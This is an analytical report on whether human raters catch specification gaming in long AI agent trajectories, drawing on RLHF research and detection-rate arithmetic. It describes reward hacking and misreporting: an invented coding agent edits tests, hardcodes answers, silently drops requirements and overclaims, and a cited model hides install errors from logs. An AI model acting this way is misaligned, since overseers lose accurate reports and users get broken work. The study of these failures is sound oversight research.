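# Can human raters catch specification gaming in long AI agent trajectories?

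## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a request, calls a tool such as a terminal or a web browser, reads the output, and continues until it stops and writes a closing summary, called the final report. The agent's trajectory is the full record of one run: the messages, any reasoning the model displays, the tool calls and their outputs, and every change to a file. Developers train agents partly on human judgement. They show people, called raters, samples of what an agent did, ask which sample is better, and adjust the agent to produce more of what the raters chose.

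The method depends on raters being able to tell good work from work that only looks good. Specification gaming, or reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated measure without doing what the task's author intended, as when a coding agent deletes a test it cannot pass. In a late 2025 note on cheating in evaluations, NIST, the US standards agency, judged cheating by the evaluator's intent, even if the prompt stated no rule or the model didn't understand that it was breaking one. This definition suits a study of raters because they cannot look inside the model, but it requires them to know what the task's author wanted.

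In early experiments, raters watched a second or two of video, but an agent's trajectory today can run to hundreds of steps. How often do people notice gaming in a record that long, how do the cases they miss affect training, and which ways of collecting feedback would catch more?

### How preferences train an agent

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, took its standard form from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Three processes run side by side:

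1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The software picks pairs of excerpts from the agent's behaviour and sends them to a rater, who marks one as better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns from all the comparisons so far to predict which excerpt a rater will prefer. Its output is the predicted reward in the first process.

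The reward model is needed because an agent may need thousands of hours of practice, and people are too slow to grade all of it. Christiano and colleagues' raters gave feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions, and the reward model extended those judgements to the rest. It learned only what raters approved of. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that an agent can exploit any difference between what is good and what people rate as good.

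The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into a scale. Write R(A) for the reward model's total score for behaviour A, added up over its steps. The predicted probability that a rater prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and 1/(1 + e⁻¹) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will pick A about 73% of the time. If a rater picks A, the penalty is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the rater picks B, the penalty is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and training shifts the scores to narrow the gap. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Chess ratings work the same way, in that the gap between two players' ratings determines the predicted chance that one beats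 the other.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95. This is a reasonable model of a rater whose attention wanders, but a poor model of one who never opens the test files, because that rater makes the same mistake every time, always in favour of the same kind of run.

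The formula is still in use. *RENEW* (2026) applies it to learned simulations of an environment, and *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it while having raters record a reason with each choice. The items being compared have grown larger. The benchmark in *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) consists of pairs of whole trajectories, including tool calls and tool responses. Developers can use such pairs to train a reward model, to pick the best of several finished runs, or to train the agent directly without a separate reward model.

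Human preferences are only one of the signals used to train coding agents. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes four: automated tests, scoring rubrics, users' reactions, and other agents that inspect the work. Tests are easy to run and their results are hard to dispute, but they usually examine only the final state of the code, so an agent that reached that state by tampering with the tests can still be rewarded. Someone who reads the trajectory could see the tampering, and this report is about whether they would.

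### A date parser, handed back four ways

In an invented example, a Python library has a parser that turns text into dates and times. It fails on three kinds of input: dates that put the day first (31/12/2025), two-digit years (31/12/25), and times with a time-zone offset (09:00+02:00). The maintainer asks an agent to fix the parser so that it reads all three. Six of the library's 40 tests fail, two for each kind of input, and the two offset tests are in their own file.

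The agent works for 150 steps, which is long but not unusual. In *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, Wang and Zhang (2026) ran unmodified agents on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks, and reported averages between 49 and 153 steps per task, depending on the model and the software around it.

In every version of the story, the agent properly repairs the first two kinds of input but makes no progress on the offsets. The versions differ in how it handles this failure.

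In an **honest partial repair**, the agent leaves the two offset tests failing and says so in its final report, so a rater has nothing hidden to find.

**Test edit.** At step 97 the agent opens the offset test file and replaces the two expected values with the wrong times that the parser returns. Every later test run passes. The evidence is one small file change, two thirds of the way through the trajectory. The test file also appears in the final list of changes, so a rater could find the edit by asking why that file was changed. But programmers do sometimes correct a faulty test, so the rater would have to work out the right time by hand to tell which value was wrong.

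**Hardcoded output.** At step 112 the agent adds a few lines to the parser that check for the exact strings in the two offset tests and return the expected answers. It leaves the test files unchanged. The added lines are part of a change of several hundred lines to the file that the maintainer asked the agent to edit, so a rater may miss them when reading, but running the parser on any offset not in the tests exposes the problem immediately.

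**Silent task substitution.** At step 27, while still planning, the agent writes in its reasoning that offsets are rare in practice and that it will leave them out. From then on it runs only the main test file. The resulting code can be identical to the code in the honest partial repair, and the two runs then differ only in whether the agent discloses the omission. The evidence is that one sentence near the start, the lack of code for offsets, and a test file the agent never ran. A rater can find the last two only by comparing the result with the request.

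Wang and Zhang document a behavior similar to this last case, which they call specification satisficing. The agent considers a choice that meets a requirement, then commits to one that does not, for a reason it finds acceptable. In their main example, the task was to repair failed fields in a data record "while preserving structured fields". The agent first planned to preserve them, then switched to a design that could overwrite them, which its reasoning described as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". It made the switch before writing any code, and the result failed two of 69 tests. Wang and Zhang sort the reasons into four types: the agent reinterprets the requirement, narrows its scope, lowers the standard, or sees a conflict with another requirement. Dropping offsets because they are rare is an example of narrowing the scope. Their definition applies whether or not the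 agent later reports the choice, so satisficing becomes silent substitution only when the final report leaves it out.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the step where the fault entered. In the larger of their two collections, 88 runs, the median fault entered 18% of the way through, so step 27 is a realistic place for trouble to start in a run of 150 steps. The figure is a rough guide, because a language model did the tracing and the faults were ordinary errors rather than gaming, mostly on question-answering tasks. Still, it suggests that a rater who starts at the end of a run starts far from the cause.

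Many raters will start at the end, and this is roughly what they would find there:

| Run | Last test output | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Honest partial repair | 38 passed, 2 failed | "Day-first dates and two-digit years now work. Time-zone offsets still fail." |
| Test edit | 40 passed | "The parser is repaired and all 40 tests pass." |
| Hardcoded output | 40 passed | "Added support for time-zone offsets. All 40 tests pass." |
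| Silent task substitution | 38 passed | "The parser now reads day-first dates and two-digit years, and its tests pass." |

On this view, the honest run looks like the worst of the four. The final reports from the other three runs mislead in different ways. After the test edit, the claim that all 40 tests pass is literally true. After the hardcoding, the claim that the code supports offsets is false. After the substitution, the report misleads mainly by omission. All three are overclaiming, which means stating or implying that the agent did more than it did.

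Cases outside an invented example can involve several types of gaming at once. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) describes a synthetic set of 517 coding trajectories that engineers checked by hand. About 39% of the instances contained more than one type of gaming, and the most common combination was changing the tests and writing code aimed at particular test cases.

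### Detection rate and false alarm rate

The detection rate is the share of flawed or gamed runs that raters flag. The false alarm rate is the share of sound runs that they flag. Neither rate means much alone, since a rater who flags every run has a perfect detection rate.

Suppose raters catch 60% of gamed runs and raise false alarms on 10% of sound ones. If 200 of 1,000 runs are gamed, they flag 120 gamed runs and 80 sound ones, so a flag is right 60% of the time. If only 50 of the 1,000 are gamed, the same raters flag 30 gamed runs and 95 sound ones, and a flag is right 24% of the time. A study that plants a defect in half its samples can therefore make raters' flags look far more trustworthy than they would be in ordinary work.

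Papers use terms differently, and some of the differences can mislead readers. Deshpande and colleagues report a "Detection Rate" of 63% for the best language model they tested, but this is a macro F1 score, an average that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. It does not mean that the model caught 63% of the gamed runs. The Qwen Team uses "false positive" for a wrong solution that passes the tests, which someone looking for bad work would call a miss.

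### Three questions to put to a rater

In preference training, raters choose the better of two runs, and neither of the two rates can be calculated from their choices. A rater may choose the run with the honest date parser over the one with the test edit because its report was clearer, without noticing the edit. Another may notice the edit and still prefer that run, with its 40 passing tests. If both runs are gamed, the rater will usually pick one anyway, and the reward model learns from the choice.

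Raters can be asked whether a run is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026), participants used a coding agent to write single functions. The agent's code was either right, wrong with failing visible checks, or silently defective, meaning that it was wrong but passed every visible check. Only close reading, careful thought about the requirements or extra tests could reveal a silent defect. The hardcoded date parser would look much like this to a participant. But correctness is different from honesty. None of the four date-parser runs does everything the maintainer asked, so a rater judging correctness should answer "no" for all four, including the honest agent's run.

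Some studies ask whether a run contains a particular kind of cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) looked for gaming with software that detects edited test files, tests hidden from the agent and language-model judges, and checked these methods against human review. Deshpande and colleagues gave three software engineers a list of gaming types and asked whether each trajectory contained any of them. On this question, the honest partial repair counts as sound, and flagging it is a false alarm. The list also makes gaming easier to find than it would be in ordinary rating. Someone who has just read "test modification" opens the test files first, while an ordinary preference rater gets no such hint. Detection rates from this kind of study therefore probably overstate how well preference raters, whose judgments matter for training, would detect gaming.

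Comparing runs doesn't always hide gaming. The language model that Deshpande and colleagues tested scored 63% when it saw each trajectory among several others, but 45% when it judged trajectories one at a time. It had been told to look for gaming, however, and comparison may not help a person who has been asked to pick the run they prefer.

### How much now rests on people checking

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects recent cases of agents that hardcode answers or exploit the tests meant to check them, and of agents that oversell their success in sessions with real users. The Qwen Team argue that for coding agents, checking a solution has become harder than producing one. They rate expert human review as faithful to what users want and hard to fool, but impossible to scale.

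Companies still rely on human checking. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agent systems in production or pilot use, with data from April to November 2025. Only 31 respondents answered the question on evaluation. Of these, 74% had people check the outputs and 52% used a language model as judge. They could choose several methods, so the figure is better evidence that human checking is common than of how heavily each team depends on it. The checking may also not be thorough. In a survey of 27 AI product companies in *AlphaEval* (2026), 70.4% relied on developers who test as a side task, and 63% had low confidence in whether a model update improves their product.

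Checking a deployed system differs from supplying training data, and only one of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used a model trained by reinforcement learning. But the two do overlap. The Qwen Team trains on users' reactions to a coding agent, so anything a user fails to notice can end up in the next model. For now, many companies keep the record short enough to read. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 68% of systems ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. The agents in Wang and Zhang's experiments averaged five to fifteen times that many steps.

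## Experiments that corrected game-playing and robot agents with short video clips

In the first large preference experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Raters saw only clips 1 to 2 seconds long, never a long trajectory. Most raters were contractors, who read a task description of one or two sentences and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. Each answer took 3 to 5 seconds on average, so a training run needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. With 700 comparisons per task, the robot agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The Atari agents were trained with 5,500 comparisons, and their results were more mixed. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 answers cost about $36, compared with about $25 for the computer time.

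The researchers told raters to pick the clip in which better things happened and to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". In the Atari games, raters were also to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, even if one agent had more lives left. The standard scoring of the robot tasks penalises large torques (turning forces at the joints), which raters cannot see in a video, so the researchers removed that penalty. This made the comparison with true reward fair, but it also means that the experiments did not test raters on a quality they could not see.

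### How long a clip should be

When Christiano and colleagues replaced short clips with single frames on the robot tasks, the agents did far worse on the same number of comparisons. In general, longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame. Raters needed a while to understand what they were looking at, however short the clip was, so a single frame took almost as long to judge as a short clip. Beyond a certain length, evaluation time grew roughly linearly with clip length, and the researchers chose the shortest clips for which this held.

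In earlier experiments, people judged whole trajectories. The researchers who used short clips collected about a hundred times as many comparisons, using less than ten times as much human time.

Later work also found that clips can be too short or too long. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a simulated four-legged robot and got better results from longer segments than from single steps. In the human study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), 50-step clips were too short for judging Hopper, a one-legged hopping robot. The researchers allowed up to 200 steps but no more, because much longer clips tend to make a reward harder to learn.

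*SP3O* (2026) puts the trade-off in mathematical form. If a rater can view N steps in total and each comparison shows two segments of length L, the number of comparisons is

$$|\mathcal{D}| = \frac{N}{2L}$$

With a total of 6,000 steps, segments of 25 steps give 120 pairwise comparisons and segments of 150 steps give 20. With short segments, the rater has to guess what would happen after each one ends, and collecting more segments does not remove the error in those guesses. Longer segments make the guesses matter less but give fewer comparisons, which makes the estimate noisier, so the best length balances the two errors.

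Judging a whole run also doesn't show which step deserved the credit. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) accepts this drawback in its experiments with simulated preferences over full trajectories. All of this work measures how well a reward model or an agent learns from clips of a given length, not how often a rater catches an exploit in them. A length that is good for learning could be bad for catching an agent's edit to a test.

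### What happened when the labels stopped

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, repeating the same rally endlessly. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains how this happens. The agent keeps exploring after the feedback ends and reaches situations that no rater has judged. The reward model's estimates of their value are sometimes too high, and training then pushes the agent towards them.

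Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this more systematically in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, using nine Atari games and clips of 25 agent steps, about 1.7 seconds. Their agents started by imitating recordings of a human player, then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons between clips, 500 collected at the outset and the rest at a falling rate during training. They assumed a person could provide 750 labels an hour, so the full set would take about nine hours. Most of the labels, though, were synthetic, produced by a program that chose whichever clip had added more to the true game score.

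The frozen reward model test had three steps:

1. Train an agent and a reward model together, with new labels arriving throughout.
2. Take the reward model from the most successful run and stop updating it.
3. Train a new agent from scratch on that fixed model.

The new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games, even though it had a finished reward model from the beginning. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. In these games the predicted reward rose during training while the true score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviours that the model scored far too high. One weakness of the learned reward was its timing. It tracked the true score well over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25, and in some games an agent could exploit a reward that came at slightly the wrong moment.

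During the original training, new labels had closed such loopholes. Once an exploit made up a noticeable share of the agent's behaviour, it appeared in the clips sent for labelling, the labels counted against it, and the reward model lowered its score. Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw predicted reward rise while true performance fell, especially with noisy labels, but they found persistent gaming only when the feedback was frozen.

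This is good evidence that fresh labels help, but much weaker evidence that human raters notice exploits. The frozen models came from the best of several runs, and only the experiments with synthetic labels had more than one run. The labels that closed the loopholes therefore almost certainly came from a program with access to the true score, which no exploit could fool. The early-labels test in Pong also used synthetic labels.

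Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran a similar comparison on a small language model that answered written instructions. A larger reward model stood in for the human raters, and its scores counted as the truth. After a single round of labels, long training drove the true score below zero. The collapse went away when, in each round, they collected new labels on the model's latest answers, retrained the reward model and restarted the language model. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and a small gap between predicted and true reward remained after the fourth. Restarting mattered because a model that had already learned to exploit its reward often failed to recover if training continued from that point. New labels therefore work better for preventing this exploitation than for correcting it, even when the labeller is never wrong.

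### Where human labels did worse than synthetic ones

Ibarz and colleagues got better results with human labels than with the program's labels in one game, Beamrider. The results were about the same in most games, and clearly worse with human labels in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

Carelessness explains only part of this. The raters mislabelled between 5% and 10% of comparisons, close to the 10% rate of random answers assumed in training the reward model. Simulated errors at that rate seriously harmed performance only in Montezuma's Revenge.

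A larger problem was that raters wanted something slightly different from what the game rewarded. In Montezuma's Revenge, the score does not penalise death, but raters marked down clips in which the character died, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit.

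Ibarz and colleagues classify the ball-dropping as a mismatch between two reward functions. It is also specification gaming, since no rater wanted an agent that dropped the ball on purpose. Raters failed to catch it even though they supplied new labels throughout training. Clip length probably contributed, because a 1.7-second clip of a clean hit shows something good but would seldom include the dropped ball that made the hit possible.

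Raters also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, perhaps to encourage it. This led to what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless movements.

The habit of rewarding progress was not always harmful. Christiano and colleagues found that in Enduro, a driving game, raters approved of any movement towards passing another car, and their agent beat one trained on the game's own score. On most of their other Atari games, human labels did as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse. In Q\*bert, however, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. The researchers suspected that short clips of this game were confusing and hard to judge.

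### The robot hand

OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences*, released alongside the 2017 paper, describes the best-known failure from this period. An agent was trained to grasp an object with a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watched through a camera and picked the clips that looked more like grasping. The agent learned to move the hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding something it had not touched. A flat image gives little sense of depth, so a hand in front of the object looked much like a hand around it.

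The designers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. OpenAI gives no figures, so there is no way to tell how many comparisons the agent won this way or how long the behavior lasted.

More labels of the same kind would have made the robot hand's problem worse. The system kept asking for comparisons during training, the clips were quick to judge, and the trick must have come up often for the agent to learn it. But each time an evaluator approved of the hovering hand, the reward model received another example in which hovering was labeled as correct. The frozen Atari models had a different fault. They misjudged situations that the labels did not cover, which accurate new labels could correct. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, write that additional feedback can correct an agent's attempts to exploit inaccuracies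 in the reward model. This holds if the people giving the feedback can see what happened. The robot hand's evaluators could not, until somebody who understood the trick changed what they were shown.

A visible flaw is much easier to correct. Lee and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker with a hand-written reward, and it earned top scores while walking on one leg. When they instead trained a walker on 200 human comparisons of one-second clips, it used both legs. The researchers did the rating and knew what to look for, so the result is better evidence that people can train out an obvious flaw than that an ordinary rater would have noticed it.

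### How much of this carries over to the date parser

Correction worked in these experiments when the exploit was visible in the clip and came up repeatedly, raters could check clips with little effort, and fresh labels arrived during training. The date-parser agent from the previous section worked for 150 steps, and most of these conditions are harder to meet for its three dishonest versions.

If a developer cut the run into clips of 25 steps, as in the Atari work, a clip could start at any of 126 steps, and 25 of those starting points would include step 97, where the agent edits the tests. About one random clip in five would therefore show the edit, and the odds are the same for the hardcoded answers at step 112.

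The clips from after the edit are a bigger problem. A rater who follows the old instructions judges only what happens in the clip and ignores how the agent got there, so forty passing tests at step 120 look better than the honest agent's two failures. Raters could follow the instructions perfectly and still reward the test edit, much as the Pong raters rewarded easy hits.

Clips are even less suited to catching silent task substitution. Apart from one sentence at step 27, the evidence is what the agent left out, and a rater who may count only witnessed events cannot count an omission.

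Showing raters the whole run gives them all the evidence but takes much more of their time. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, had people compare videos of agents attempting tasks in the game Minecraft, such as finding a cave or building a house. Human players took between one and six and a half minutes on average, depending on the task. The 3,049 comparisons took 273 hours, or a little over five minutes each, though this included explaining the choice and answering at least four further questions. At that pace, the 6,800 comparisons in the full Atari schedule would take about 600 hours instead of nine. Carefully reading two runs of the date parser, which total 300 steps of commands, output and code, would probably take longer than comparing two Minecraft videos.

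Long runs can also be hard to compare. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team, in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), recorded five-minute sessions in which people gave an agent instructions in a simulated house. Two sessions usually had too little in common for raters to sensibly judge which was better, so the team had them skim each recording and click wherever the agent made clear progress or a clear mistake. Raters clicked about 14 times per session.

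Coding agents can also repeat an exploit, but the repetition is harder to recognize than in the endless Pong rally, which filled clip after clip with the same movement. A coding agent edits a test once in a run, and the next run may involve another programming language, a different test file and a different plausible reason for the edit. If training rewards editing tests, raters will get more chances to see it, but each case may look new to them, and the reward model has to learn what the cases have in common.

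Fresh labels are the easiest condition to keep. In the Atari experiments with human raters, new labels arrived only about every six hours, after roughly 1.2 million agent steps, and a developer today could pay for labels at that rate. But for the date parser, raters who look only at the final test results would repeat the robot-hand mistake with each new batch of labels. The nearest equivalent of the white lines in the robot-hand experiment would be a screen that first shows raters the changed test file or a list of the tests that the agent never ran.

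## What a missed exploit does to the learned reward

Training discourages gaming as long as gamed runs lose most of their comparisons with honest ones, so raters do not have to catch every exploit. A short calculation gives the detection rate they need.

### The detection threshold

Suppose a rater compares a gamed run with an honest one. With probability d the rater detects the exploit, and then always rejects the gamed run. A rater who misses it goes by appearances and prefers the gamed run with probability q. The gamed run therefore wins with probability

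$$w = (1-d)\,q$$

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this win rate corresponds to a reward gap of ln(w/(1−w)) between the gamed run and the honest one. The gap is positive when w is above one half, so training reinforces gaming when

$$d < 1 - \frac{1}{2q}$$

With q = 0.9, the threshold detection rate is about 44%. If raters detect 60% of exploits, gamed runs win 36% of the time, and the reward model scores gaming below honest work. If raters detect only 30%, gamed runs win 63% of the time, and the reward model scores gaming above honest work.

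The threshold depends on how much better the gamed run looks. In the date-parser example, the run with the edited tests ends with 40 passing tests and the honest partial repair ends with two failures, so a q of 0.9 is plausible. If the honest agent had fixed all three kinds of input, the two runs would look about equally good, q would be near 0.5, and the threshold would be near zero. Even a small chance of detection would then make gaming a losing strategy. Raters therefore need to be most alert on tasks that the agent cannot do honestly.

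In practice, the threshold is probably higher than 0.44, because that figure depends on two optimistic assumptions about raters. The first is that they always reject an exploit they notice. If they reject it only 80% of the time, perhaps because they like the 40 passing tests anyway, the threshold rises to 0.57. The second is that they never suspect an honest run. If they wrongly suspect 10% of honest runs, and go by appearances whenever they suspect both runs or neither, the threshold is 0.50.

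Automatic checkers that mark single answers right or wrong have a similar turning point. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the direction of learning depends on the share of right answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Learning goes in the right direction if the difference is positive, drifts if it is zero, and reverses if it is negative. A human rater can produce a negative difference by following a sensible-looking rule. For example, a rater who judges each run by whether its last test output shows any failures would accept the test edit and reject the honest partial repair.

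### Why an average detection rate misleads

Exploits are not equally easy to spot. Suppose an agent sometimes deletes a failing test file, which raters detect 90% of the time, and equally often changes one expected value inside a test, which they detect 10% of the time. With q = 0.9 for both, the results are:

| Exploit | Detection rate | Wins against honest runs | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude (deleted file) | 90% | 9% | −2.31 |
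| Subtle (changed value) | 10% | 81% | +1.45 |
| Both together | 50% | 45% | −0.20 |

A reward model that can distinguish the two exploits will give them different scores, and training will then move the agent away from deleting files and towards changing values. A developer who looked only at the bottom row would miss this, because it shows that raters catch half of all gaming, which is above the threshold, and that gamed runs lose more often than they win.

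The size of that movement depends on the training method. Many methods penalise an agent for straying from its starting behaviour. With the penalty at strength 1, training that fully optimised its objective would multiply the ratio of subtle gaming to honest work by about 4.3. Halving the penalty would square that factor, to about 18.

The average detection rate also falls during training, even if raters stay just as careful. Once crude exploits make up less than about 43% of gamed runs, gamed runs win most of their comparisons. Once no crude exploits remain, raters detect only 10% of gamed runs.

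Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general result that supports this reasoning. It concerns "hidden context", meaning anything that affected a rater's choice but is missing from the training data. Here, that would be whether the rater opened the right file. With hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks each option by its average win rate against all the others, which gives the same ranking as a voting rule called the Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) restates the result and adds that training then shifts the model towards responses with higher Borda counts.

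The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give every option its own score. A real reward model might be unable to tell a changed test value from a deleted test file. It would then penalize subtle gaming along with crude gaming, but it might also penalize an honest correction to a faulty test.

### When both runs are gamed

Raters will sometimes compare two gamed runs. Suppose they detect the exploit in the first with probability d₁ and in the second with probability d₂, independently. They reject a run if it is the only one in which they notice anything, and otherwise choose at random. The second run wins with probability

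$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{d_1 - d_2}{2}$$

so the better concealed exploit wins. If the first run contains the crude exploit and the second the subtle one, the second wins 90% of the time. Averaged over its comparisons with the other two kinds of run, subtle gaming wins 85.5%, honest work 55% and crude gaming 9.5%. By the Borda count, subtle gaming comes first. (Fitting one set of scores to all three kinds of comparison at once shrinks its lead over honest work from 1.45 to about 1.15, but the order stays the same.)

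Comparisons between two gamed runs become more common as gaming spreads. If 20% of runs are gamed, 4% of random pairs contain two gamed runs and 32% contain one. If 80% are gamed, the figures are 64% and 32%. Most labels then indicate only which exploit is harder to see, not whether honest work is better. Letting raters decline a comparison, as Christiano and colleagues did, helps only when the rater notices that both runs are bad.

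### What happens with faulty automatic checkers

Experiments with automatic checkers give some evidence that the average error rate is a poor guide to how much errors harm learning. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on arithmetic problems with a deliberately faulty checker. When the checker made moderate numbers of random errors, the models learned more slowly but reached about the same level. When it consistently accepted a certain kind of wrong answer, the models either stopped improving too early or got much worse.

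One faulty checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50 of training, the model had learned to produce such answers, so the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer it gave. Another version of the checker had half the range, accepting near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. It made fewer errors at the start, but the models trained with it ended up worse.

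Another checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model started writing Python-like code and inventing its output, rather than just adding the word to its usual working, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. When the required word was "Certainly", the model opened its answers with "Certainly!" and mostly still did the arithmetic properly, so its accuracy levelled off below the normal result.

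Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how common the accepted behaviour was at the start and whether it tended to occur with correct answers. Behaviours that were rare at first and occurred with wrong answers mostly died out. An exploit that raters would miss may therefore do little harm if the agent hardly ever tries it, at least until something else makes it more common.

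In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and similarly concluded that the harm depended less on how often a checker erred than on whether the model could find and reproduce the error. They found no training experiments with checkers for long agent tasks, and their review mostly concerns software that marks answers. Applying their conclusion to people who compare long trajectories is therefore an inference, though the mechanism is the same.

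### How length lowers detection

A rater with a fixed amount of time sees a smaller share of a longer run. Suppose a run has N steps, the rater reads n of them at random, and the exploit is visible in k steps. The chance of seeing at least one of those steps is approximately

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^k$$

A rater who reads 20 of 200 steps has a 10% chance of seeing a one-step exploit and about a 41% chance of seeing a five-step exploit. Reading 20 steps would give the rater a 40% chance of seeing the one-step exploit in a 50-step run and a 13% chance in the date parser's 150-step run.

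If raters recognise every exploit they see and q is 0.9, the one-step exploit wins 81% of its comparisons with honest runs, as the subtle exploit above did. The five-step exploit wins about 53%. Training reinforces both, but the reward gap is 1.45 for the short exploit and only 0.11 for the long one. Training on long runs therefore favours exploits that leave few traces, even if raters would recognise any exploit they saw.

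To reach the detection threshold, the rater would have to read 89 of the 200 steps for the one-step exploit and 22 for the five-step exploit. If the rater recognises only half of the one-step exploits they see, they would have to read 178 steps.

Modeling raters as reading at random is too pessimistic for exploits that show up in the list of changed files, such as the date parser's test edit. A good rater goes to that list, which gathers evidence from the whole run in one place.

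For other exploits, the 10% figure is too optimistic. A rater who reads only the end of a run cannot see a decision the agent made near the start, as in the silent substitution. Raters may also see a step without recognising that something is wrong with it. The figure illustrates how length can hide an exploit and is not an estimate of how often real raters find one.

### Raters who know that they see only part of the record

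So far, we have assumed that raters who miss an exploit take the run at face value. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens with more careful raters, who allow for the possibility that something went wrong that they couldn't see.

In their model, s is what really happened and o is the part that the rater can see, such as a log. The rater considers everything that could have produced the log, gives each possibility a probability B(s | o), and values the log at the average:

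$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

G(s) is the true value of what happened. The reward model learns G_obs, but the developer uses it as if it were G because ordinary preference training assumes that raters see everything. The analysis assumes that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and that the developer has unlimited comparisons, so any failure comes from the raters' limited view.

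One of their examples is an agent that installs graphics drivers and then decides whether to try installing CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on graphics chips. The agent can keep error messages out of the log by adding a few characters to its command. Installing the drivers alone earns a reward of 1, and installing both earns 11. If the CUDA installation fails, the total drops to −4, or to −5 if the agent hides the error and the penalty for hiding is set at 1.

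If the log mentions the drivers and nothing else, the rater cannot tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. Suppose the rater thinks the two are equally likely. The silent log then looks worth −2, halfway between 1 and −5. That is bad, but it is better than the −4 of an honest error message. If half of all attempts succeed, the agent's options compare as follows:

| After installing the drivers | True average value | Average value to the rater |
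|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training picks the last option, even though logging errors is better. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent's behaviour looks better to raters than the best behaviour does, and that raters overestimate it more. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the paper's researchers, told Filan that an agent that finds the trick by trial and error also counts.

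In this case, a more suspicious rater removes the incentive to hide errors, provided the rater believes a silent log has more than a 5/6 chance of concealing a failure. At a probability of 0.9, the rater values a silent log at −4.4, which is lower than the value of an honest error message.

But a suspicious rater can also reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose attempts to install CUDA succeed only one time in ten. The best choice is then to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1. Stopping produces the same silent log, however, so the suspicious rater values it at −4.4. An openly logged attempt averages −2.5 and looks better. Training therefore produces an agent that attempts an installation that will probably fail, because a visible error proves that the agent hid nothing. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the agent corrects the rater's underestimate of its work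 but does worse work as a result. In the interview, Emmons accepted a description of it as a tax on caution. A developer can tell raters how suspicious to be, but too little suspicion rewards hiding and too much rewards constant displays of good behaviour.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur if no policy is both the best-looking and truly the best, assuming that the same events always produce the same record. The amount by which a policy looks better than it is equals the rater's average overestimate minus the average underestimate. This amount is larger for the best-looking policy than for the truly best one, because the best-looking policy looks better but is worse. The average overestimate must therefore be higher, or the average underestimate lower.

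### Modelling what raters believe

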